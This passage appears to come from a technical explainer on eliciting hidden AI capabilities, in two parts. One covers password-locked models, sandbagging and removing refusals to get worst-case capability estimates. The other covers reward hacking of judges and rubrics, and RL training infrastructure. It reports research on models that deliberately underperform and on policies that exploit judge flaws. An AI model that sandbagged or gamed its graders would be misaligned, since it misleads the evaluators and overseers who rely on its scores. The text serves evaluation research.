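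They then tried to recover the skill by training without the password. The locked model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover. The table summarises the results for four tasks.

| Task | Problems | Strong model | Weak model | Training on good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Nearly full recovery from very few examples | Most of the skill recovered |
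| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Nearly full recovery from very few examples | Much less successful |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Large gap remained | Most of the skill recovered |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Nearly full recovery from a few hundred examples | – |

On tasks that require long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the locking must have left the skill almost intact. Multiple-choice questions took more examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. On the task of explaining errors, the gap disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model, so the original reference explanations were probably hard for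 the locked model to imitate.

Recovery also spread between subjects. Demonstrations in one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on either code or mathematics helped unlock both. This often happened even when each subject had its own password. An evaluator might therefore unlock a hazardous skill with harmless demonstrations from another field, although the experiments didn't include any hazardous skills.

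Fine-tuning might hide a skill only superficially, which would make these locks unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some of these models from the start of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as the others, but the number was still small.

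The results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, because of its own goals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that such a model may be harder to unlock than one that only checks for a password. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they trained their strong models specifically on the tasks, which probably made the hidden skill more prominent, and so easier to recover, than it would be in an ordinary model.

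### Comparing fine-tuning with prompting

Training is expensive, so evaluators also need to know how much of a hidden skill they could recover without it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) examined this. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), that study used password-locked models to test prompts containing worked examples, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

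*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden skills in its tests, but *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside the network while it generates a response, did not. The paper recommends fine-tuning.

The same paper challenges the steering result. Its method copies selected internal activity from a reference into the locked model, without changing any weights. On multiple-choice reasoning, this recovered as much as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also recovered hidden coding ability in three models. The earlier failure may therefore have been due to the particular form of steering used. However, these models all had the same kind of lock, and a method that finds a password check may not find a more complicated cause of poor performance.

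Some researchers build harder locks for this reason. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a "circuit-broken" model, which is an ordinary password-locked model trained further so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is missing. The researchers also needed an example of honest behaviour from the locked model. They didn't use the password to get one, because an evaluator may not know it. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue, which recovered part of the skill without any training. An evaluator who can write the start of a model's answer should try this before a training run and include it in the baseline.

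### Demonstrations or rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a good answer that someone else has supplied. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, but the model has to produce the good ones itself. If y* is a demonstration for input x, one supervised step has the form

change in θ ∝ ∇ log π(y* | x)

Averaged over the responses the model might write, the reinforcement learning step given earlier becomes

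change in θ ∝ Σ π(y | x) × A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

with the sum running over all possible responses. Here π(y | x) multiplies the effect of each response, so a correct answer that the model almost never writes has almost no effect. In the supervised step, the demonstration has its full effect however unlikely the model was to write it.

Supervised training is the natural choice when good demonstrations exist, but its results depend on their quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. More examples didn't close the gap. The problem gets worse as models improve, because nobody can write good enough demonstrations of a skill if the model is better at it than every available expert.

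Reinforcement learning can train a model to outperform the best available demonstration, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues had most success with two simple methods. In *expert iteration*, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 attempts. The other method repeated rounds of DPO, the preference training described earlier, on two attempts at each of 1,100 problems. They also tried PPO but struggled to get it to work.

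If 1% of answers are correct, a round of expert iteration contains about six correct answers. All of them enter the training set of 64, so about 10% of the examples are correct and the next version of the model should succeed more often. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, about 94% of rounds contain no correct answers, so all 64 examples in those rounds are wrong.

In the experiments, recovery worked when the weak behaviour was already good enough to produce some correct answers. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce.

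The two methods also work well together. After brief supervised training on mediocre answers, models often reached high scores in fewer steps of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the supervised stage worked best when stopped earlier than the validation score suggested. With more training, a model may also learn to imitate the errors in the answers, as their explanation for the related problem with mediocre demonstrations suggests.

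Jang and colleagues provide stronger evidence for trying both reinforcement learning and supervised training. They trained reasoning models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and some of these models kept their scores low throughout reinforcement learning. Supervised training on harmless examples of good work quickly restored the suppressed skills. So when reinforcement learning fails to elicit a skill, an evaluator who has even a few good demonstrations should train the model on them before concluding that the skill is absent.

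Demonstrations don't always help, though. Wallace and colleagues collected successful solutions to security challenges from a precursor of OpenAI's o3 model and trained gpt-oss on them. They also had gpt-oss rewrite the solutions in its own words, in case the unfamiliar style was the problem. Neither version improved gpt-oss's performance. It may already have been close to the limit of its ability on these challenges, or the demonstrations may have been unsuitable.

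### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used this kind of training to inform the decision about whether to release the models. They trained separate versions of the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, for biology and cybersecurity. They used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They then tested whether either version reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology, for example, means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

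For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while reasoning. The training data combined public and private biology questions, general browsing tasks and the requests used to remove refusals. Early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers also had o3 insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

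The model's scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and could use the browser. Even after the targeted training, it was still below the expert level at finding errors in procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the others. In tests with the outside organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing.

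Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. In simulated networks that require a longer series of steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing also helped little, because the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts and got useful information from browsing in only 4%.

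Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time poorly, making mistakes with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss had already received so much training in general problem-solving that further training on security tasks added little.

The researchers also tried to raise the cybersecurity score in other ways. Letting the model choose the best of several actions at each step helped only slightly. Repeated attempts at the same challenge helped more, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be practical for an attacker searching published code for vulnerabilities, but hard to hide on a live system.

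OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI then released the weights.

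The comparison with other open models is the stronger part of this argument. Wallace and colleagues gave those models no special training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The conclusion about High is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple and more elaborate systems of cooperating agents might have done better, all of which would make the estimate too low. But few attackers have a training system as good as OpenAI's.

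As a partial control, the researchers also tested whether halving several sources of biology data in gpt-oss's original training had weakened the model. They used the same method to remove refusals from o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full data. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the filtering had apparently not weakened gpt-oss much. This also suggests that an attacker could not gain much by restoring the missing data.

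### What developers did in 2026

Developers' 2026 safety reports rely mainly on helpful-only versions of their models and give less evidence about further training in hazardous fields. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April, uses a version without alignment training as an upper-bound baseline for tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would have no access to the weights. That assumption is reasonable for Muse Spark as released, but it does not cover an attacker who steals the weights, and it would not hold for an open-weight model.

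Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version remained well below the level required to do so. The ordinary version continued to refuse, which alone would have been little evidence of what the model could do.

Anthropic has also checked whether models hold back during such tests. According to its description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it randomly chose 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This can catch an obvious refusal that would otherwise count as a wrong answer, but a subtle deliberate mistake may look like an honest one.

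OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that it tried several elicitation methods, including prompting and additional software around the model. It describes the resulting scores as a lower bound and says that fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out more. The ordinary version of Astra had already reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High", so OpenAI didn't need a fine-tuned version to establish this.

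Refusals had a large effect on one of the biology tests. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90%. Astra would have had to answer ten of those 16 correctly to reach the expert level. OpenAI's method gives an upper limit, but a helpful-only version could have answered the questions and given a more precise result.

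OpenAI used a helpful-only version for tests of more advanced biological skills. It did slightly better than the ordinary model on two of three new prediction tasks and slightly worse on the third, and neither version reached OpenAI's threshold on any of them. Refusals therefore probably did not cause the ordinary model's low scores, though training on similar tasks might still have raised them.

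How much a helpful-only version reveals may also depend on the model's size. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, removes the safeguards from open-weight models and compares each model before and after. In its tests of Llama 3 models, the gap in compliance with harmful requests was wider for larger models. A developer that publishes several sizes should therefore test the largest directly rather than assume that the gap found in a smaller one still applies.

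For an open-weight release, a helpful-only test covers only the easiest change an attacker could make. In the gpt-oss biology tests, removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement, so a helpful-only test with good tools might have come fairly close to the full result. But Wallace and colleagues could establish this only by doing the additional training, and the proportions may differ for a model with less training in reasoning and tool use.

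## Writing a reward and a judge that hold up under search

Training makes any response the judge accepts more likely, including those it accepts by mistake. In an early search by Chowdhury and colleagues for encouragement of self-harm, the judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. This mistake would hardly matter in ordinary transcripts, because few mention ice. But a search keeps and refines whatever scores well, and advice about ice is much easier to get from a model than real encouragement of self-harm. The researchers write that automated search often exploits gaps in a rubric, especially when the behaviour is hard to elicit.

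Suppose a tested model encourages self-harm in one response in 10,000 and suggests ice in one in 100. If the judge accepts every response that encourages self-harm and half of those that suggest ice, the ice responses earn 50 times as many rewards, so the early updates mostly train the policy to elicit advice about ice.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this kind of arithmetic. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using only the reward from a judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some judges accepted empty answers, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model wrote it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was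 the one with the highest product. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only six of the 12 runs.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. However, the original model produced the exploitable patterns too rarely for any run to exploit them, so the researchers had planted them in its training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy will find first than of how often policies find such flaws without planting.

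All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones, so an accepted trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. A search for a rare behaviour is a more extreme case, because the only accepted response in a large group gets a very large advantage even if the judge was wrong to accept it.

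Judge errors can also become more common as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel much more often before training, it stayed between 15% and 28%, so a better judge reduces the problem considerably but doesn't remove it.

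### WeirdChat's judging procedure

A hypothetical version of WeirdChat's yes/no rubric for self-harm might have the judge decide first whether the response recommends an action, and then whether that action would injure someone who followed the advice as written. Ordinary advice about ice would get a yes to the first question but a no to the second.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and the types of error they found suggest why this format helps. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or text on the same topic. Asking about each requirement separately should reduce the first type of error, and making the judge quote the relevant passage should reduce the second. The proportions hardly changed during training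 or between the two judges, so a researcher can prepare for all three types before a run begins.

To refine a draft rubric, a person reads transcripts that the search found using it and labels whether each one really shows the behaviour. Where the person and the judge disagree, a language model revises the rubric to match the human labels. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated this until the labels "matched consistently".

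The main strength of this procedure is that the transcripts come from the search itself. Transluce's essay *Toward a public science of model behavior* recommends building rubrics from concrete examples because they reveal exceptions that are hard to anticipate. According to OpenAI, developers calibrate such rubrics against only a small set of human preferences. If those preferences concern ordinary responses, they will cover few of the mistakes that a search finds.

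The WeirdChat announcement does not report the final agreement between the judge and the human labels. That figure would need to come from transcripts not used to revise the rubric, because a rubric can fit the labels used to improve it and still fail on others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 software directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. The transcripts should also come from a new search, since a revised rubric may have different gaps.

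Reviewing the search results is also much better at catching transcripts the judge wrongly accepted than ones it wrongly rejected, because the search mostly returns accepted transcripts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known types of fault in a set of customer-service conversations, and shows that a reported rate of zero from such a judge gives no information about the true rate. The reviewer should therefore also label some rejected transcripts, including some that were nearly accepted.

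Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge. Models grading with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but models grading without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A similar check for elicitation is to have someone read the highest-scoring transcripts without the rubric and say whether they show the behaviour that prompted the investigation. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing defects in the rubric before training, since most existing remedies act only during training.

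### The rest of the reward

An investigator's reward usually has to cover the prompt as well as the response. Each term added to the reward prevents one kind of failure and can cause another.

| Part of the reward | What it prevents | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unnatural prompts | Gibberish that no user would write | The search avoids odd but real inputs, such as badly misspelled messages |
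| Penalty for asking outright | Instructions to repeat a text or to misbehave | A strict filter rejects ordinary prompts that only mention the subject |
| Credit for novelty | Endless rewordings of one successful prompt | The investigator earns reward for new prompts that elicit nothing, or for new ways to mislead the judge |
| Graded score in place of yes/no | Groups in which every rollout scores zero | The policy settles for near misses, or learns from noise in the scores |

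If the reward simply adds these parts together, a fluent and original prompt can score well without eliciting anything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) avoids this by multiplying. Its score for a response is

a × (c + d) / 200

where a measures how well the response fits the goal, c how harmful it is and d how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A harmful and detailed response to the wrong goal has a = 0 and c = d = 10, so it scores 0. A plain average of the three, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would have given it 0.67. The same paper multiplies the prompt's score by its faithfulness to the goal.

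The judge must also check for the specific behaviour being tested. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) found cases where their judge credited a breach of the policy under test when that policy had not been breached. In their invented example, the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, and the reply gives away someone's email address and phone number but no recipe. The response is bad, but it should not count towards that goal.

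Queries can sometimes stay natural without a penalty for unnaturalness. In one of their two methods, Rahn and colleagues train a model to propose categories of query, and score each category by combining the results of several queries sampled from it. A separate model, which the search doesn't train, writes the queries, so they stay natural and varied. The reward doesn't have to include novelty either. Li's investigators had a diversity term in their objective, but Liu and colleagues remove near-duplicate prompts before each update, which prevents one prompt from dominating the training data.

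The choice between graded and yes/no scores has a large effect on training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses three levels of reward: a low one for output from which no prompt can be extracted, a slightly higher one for a well-formed prompt that fails, and a high one for success. Once the investigator has learned the format, every failed prompt earns the same reward, so it again learns nothing from a group without a success. Liu and colleagues grade responses from 0 to 1, which distinguishes partial engagement from a clear refusal.

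GRPO can turn small differences between graded scores into large advantages, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all fail, and the judge gives them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The mean is 0.105 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the last rollout has an advantage of 1.73. It would get the same advantage if it were the only success in the group, although the difference may just be noise in the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues reduce this effect by adding 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing. This lowers the advantage for the small difference to about 0.14, but lowers that of a real lone success only to about 1.41.

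They also exclude a rollout from training if the tested model returns nothing or the program can't read the judge's verdict. Counting these errors as successes could teach the investigator to cause them, while counting them as failures would discourage prompts that might have worked.

For reporting, a graded score still needs a fixed cut-off, such as the 7 out of 10 that Anthropic uses in Bloom. Otherwise, an average that rises from 2 to 5 could look like success even if no response fully shows the behaviour.

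### False flags when the behaviour is rare

A judge with a very low error rate can still produce mostly false flags when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 rollouts. A judge that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 9 real cases and about 100 false ones. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 9/109, or about 8%. The flagged rate is 0.109%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

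Researchers do report rates this low. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of success in 0.1% of 3,627 transcripts from the organisation's own coding agents, or about four transcripts. A judge that wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand would, on average, flag about as many even if no agent had oversold anything.

If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula corrects the overall figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

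true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, here 0.9. *Specificity* is the share of other cases that it passes, here 0.999. The formula gives 0.00009/0.899, which is the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

But the corrected rate depends heavily on the estimated specificity. If the researcher believed that the judge wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary responses, when it actually flags 0.1%, the corrected rate would be more than six times too high. If they believed it was 0.11%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. To estimate a false-flag rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the researcher would have to label about 100,000 ordinary responses by hand. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, applies the correction because its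 judge flags too much, but treats the uncorrected estimate as its main result. For a rare behaviour, checking the flagged transcripts is usually more practical.

The next table shows how a second check would change the example. Each second judge also catches 90% of the real cases it sees.

| Check on the 109 flagged transcripts | Real cases kept | False flags kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
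| Second judge with independent errors | 8.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Second judge that repeats a tenth of the false flags | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Second judge that repeats half of them | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Careful human reader | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Almost all the benefit depends on the two judges making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, partly because the models share errors. A person could read all 109 transcripts in about five and a half hours, at three minutes each, which is little work compared with generating 100,000 rollouts. Neither check recovers the real case that the first judge missed.

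These calculations assume that the judge's error rates stay constant. Those rates change during training because the policy produces more and more responses that the judge misclassifies. As a result, precision among the highest-scoring rollouts can fall well below the precision measured on ordinary responses.

### A check before scaling up

A short trial run can expose many of these problems. The researcher labels perhaps 50 of its highest-scoring transcripts by hand, choosing them from many different prompts because 50 responses to one prompt may test only one possible misreading. If 45 of them really show the behaviour, precision among the highest-scoring transcripts is probably between about 79% and 96%.

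If many are false, the researcher revises the rubric and repeats the trial, because fixing one error often leaves another to exploit. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern the model had exploited first and started again. The model exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The researcher can also look directly for weaknesses in the judge. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) automated this for reward models, which are trained to score responses, and found one that gave a response a higher score if it had extra spaces between words. Lyu and colleagues sampled their starting model 4,000 times, about 5% of the responses in a full run, and found every pattern that could win. However, they knew which patterns to look for, and a researcher with a new rubric usually does not.

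A second judge, preferably from a different model family, should then grade a sample of rollouts throughout the main run without contributing to the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 steps while training an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Their second judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which made it too expensive to use on every rollout. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the second judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the scores at any one step, but not why one fell while the other rose.

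A usable rule is therefore to stop the run if the second judge's score falls at two consecutive checks while the training judge's score rises. The training reward alone does not show when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or just before the end, even in runs where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps is also unreliable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for responses that praise themselves. In the six runs where the model learned to exploit the bias, it began doing so anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They identified the starting point by looking for both a widening gap between the biased and unbiased scores and a growing share of high-scoring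 responses that exploited the bias. A researcher who doesn't know the bias in advance can approximate the second sign by reading a few top-scoring transcripts at each check. Reading transcripts also helps when both judges share an error, because their scores may then rise together and never trigger the rule.

Yang and colleagues also tried to make exploitation harder by leaving out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, using the same selection for every rollout in a group. On science questions, this raised the second judge's average late-training score from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell from its peak. The method is better suited to a checklist in which each criterion adds to the score than to a decision procedure like WeirdChat's, where omitting the question about injury would let advice about ice pass again.

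## Running thousands of rollouts at once

Rare behaviours take many rollouts to find, and a large run produces thousands for every policy update. The software that manages these rollouts has settings for how long each one can run, which ones to repeat and which to discard. Engineers choose these settings mainly to save computing time, but the settings can also change how often a behaviour seems to occur.

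### The path of one rollout

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one such system in detail. The company built it to train a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, but a search for latent behaviours would need the same parts. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program.

A central program, the controller, takes the task from a queue and passes it to a *problem worker*, which requests a group of rollouts. Each request goes to a *rollout worker*, which manages one attempt from beginning to end. The rollout worker sends the opening prompt to an *inference server*, a set of chips that holds a copy of the policy and generates text.

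When the response comes back, the rollout worker checks whether it contains a tool call. If the call is a command, the worker normally runs it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where the model's code can't affect other machines. The worker adds the output to the next request, and the exchange continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or time.

A grader, which is the judge in a search for a behaviour, then scores the answer. The problem worker turns the group's scores into advantages and returns the group to the controller, which filters the finished rollouts and sends them in batches to the trainer. In many systems, finished rollouts wait in a *buffer* until the trainer is ready. The trainer updates the policy and sends the new weights to the inference servers.

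Most of the hardware generates text. In Microsoft AI's largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips did this and the other 768 trained the model. With that many chips, some servers regularly crash or hang, so each server tests itself and restarts if necessary, and the system sends failed requests to another server. A separate monitor detects when every part seems to be working but training has stopped advancing.

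The problem worker starts each group with 16 rollouts and requests another 128 only if the proportion of successes falls within a preset range. This saves computation on tasks that the model always or never solves, but it is a poor default for rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in 1% of rollouts, there is about an 85% chance that none of the first 16 will show it, so a range that excludes zero would usually make the system drop the prompt.

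This kind of filter can also distort the measured rate. If a researcher calculates the rate only from groups of 16 that contain at least one success, a behaviour with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 6.7%. The calculation has to include the discarded rollouts.

### What an investigator adds

When the policy is an investigator, each rollout uses three models: the investigator, the tested model and the judge. Only the investigator's weights change, so the trainer never has to send new weights to the servers that run the other two.

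The investigator may need the least hardware of the three models. Suppose it writes a prompt of 100 tokens, the tested model gives four responses of 500 tokens each, and the judge writes 200 tokens about each response. The investigator writes about 3% of these 2,900 tokens. If all three models generate text at the same speed, the best division of 64 GPUs is about 2 for the investigator, 44 for the tested model and 18 for the judge. This estimate leaves out the time needed to read prompts, which can be considerable for a judge with a long rubric. A reward based on the propensity bound also needs hardware to run the proposal model and to score its responses.

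If one of these models is too slow, work piles up in front of it. When the judge falls behind, for example, the investigator may have changed several times before the scores for its earlier prompts arrive.

A frozen tested model is better for measurement because all its responses come from the same model, however late they reach the trainer. When the tested model is the policy being trained, it changes during the run, so a rate calculated from responses across the whole run doesn't describe any single version of it.

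### Waiting for the longest rollout

In *synchronous* training, every rollout in a batch has to finish before the trainer updates the policy. Suppose a batch contains 4,096 rollouts with an average length of 20,000 tokens, or about 82 million tokens in total. If 64 GPUs generate 2,000 tokens a second each, this takes 640 seconds. But if one rollout is 100,000 tokens long and grows by 50 tokens a second, the batch takes 2,000 seconds, and the GPUs use only 32% of their capacity over that time.

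More GPUs would not solve this. With 128 of them, the total work would take 320 seconds, but the longest rollout would still take 2,000 because a model has to generate the tokens of a response in order. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *DORA* that generation speed depends mainly on memory access, so extra computing power does little to speed up a single response.

Such differences in length are realistic. Lambert writes that reasoning problems can require from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer. Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan found that the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times as long as the median, both on a public set of mathematics problems and in the company's own training.

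In *asynchronous* training, the servers start a new rollout whenever one finishes, and the trainer updates the policy whenever it has enough finished rollouts. If all 64 GPUs stay busy generating, they produce a batch's worth of tokens every 640 seconds, 3.1 times as fast as before. The real gain is smaller because the trainer needs its own GPUs. If it takes 16 of the 64, the other 48 produce a batch every 853 seconds, about 2.3 times as fast as before. These figures leave out the time the synchronous system would spend not generating during each update.

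Some waiting remains, because the system can't calculate a group's advantages until the whole group has finished. If one rollout in 100 is very long, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a very long rollout, as do about 72% of groups of 128. The servers can work on other groups in the meantime, but the finished rollouts in the delayed group become more out of date.

The system also has to do something with unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive.

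| Treatment of a long rollout | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon it once enough others have finished | The next batch can start early | Long responses are missing from the data |
| Pause it, load the new weights and continue | All the text is kept | One response comes from several policies, and the server has to process the earlier text again |
| Finish it on servers that keep the old weights | The whole response comes from one policy | The servers have to hold several versions, and the system has to keep moving rollouts between them |

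### Staleness and the importance ratio

Not waiting increases staleness, the number of training updates between the policy that generated a rollout and the policy that the trainer updates with it. If the policy changes every 640 seconds, a rollout that takes 2,000 seconds will be three updates old when it finishes.

The update described earlier assumes that the responses come from the current policy. If the old policy wrote a particular response with a probability of 0.2 and the current one would write it with a probability of 0.3, the stale data contain too few examples of it. The *importance ratio* corrects for this:

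r = π_current(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Here the ratio is 1.5, so the trainer counts each example one and a half times. This is the importance sampling described earlier. With enough samples, it gives the same average as new responses from the current policy would.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can become enormous when the response is long. If each of 20,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the product is about 480 million. Systems therefore often apply a separate ratio to each token, which is less exact but much more stable.

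The clipping rule also limits the effect of stale data. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once the ratio of its current probability to its old one exceeds 1.2. Stale tokens can pass this threshold before the update begins. For example, if a token from a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy and later updates have raised it to 0.13, its ratio is already 1.3, so it doesn't contribute.

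Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, use a "decoupled" version of PPO to deal with this problem. It splits the ratio into two factors:

π_current / π_old = (π_recent / π_old) × (π_current / π_recent)

The first factor sets the token's weight, and the clipping rule applies only to the second. When the update begins, the recent and current policies are the same, so the second factor is 1 and the token can still contribute, with a weight of 1.3.

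To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied the maximum staleness. The scores below are percentages on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Maximum staleness | Score with ordinary PPO | Score with decoupled PPO | Tokens used in training per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 128,700 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 269,300 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 356,600 |
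| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 356,600 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 371,700 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 382,400 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 396,800 |

A maximum staleness of two updates gave most of the speedup, with almost no loss in score under decoupled PPO. Allowing more than eight made the model noticeably worse and training only slightly faster. The scores for ordinary PPO don't fall steadily as staleness increases, so chance differences between runs probably affected them. The experiment doesn't show how much staleness is safe when the behaviour is rare and a few successful rollouts account for most of each update.

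Limits on the ratio may affect rare behaviours more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.5 can at most double its probability, so its ratio can't exceed 2. A token with a probability of 0.001 can become six times as likely and still be rare. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) ignored any token with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5, which would exclude the second token. This would slow learning but not prevent it, because new rollouts from the updated policy start with a ratio close to 1.

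Staleness also accumulates after generation. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that occur while the system is generating a rollout from those that occur while the finished rollout waits in the buffer. In its unfiltered runs, more updates occurred during the wait when the buffer had a persistent backlog. The paper proposes rejecting some rollouts before training, using a score based on both kinds of staleness. An operator who can reallocate hardware could instead move some GPUs from inference to training, which would shorten the queue without discarding data.

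### Measured speed-ups

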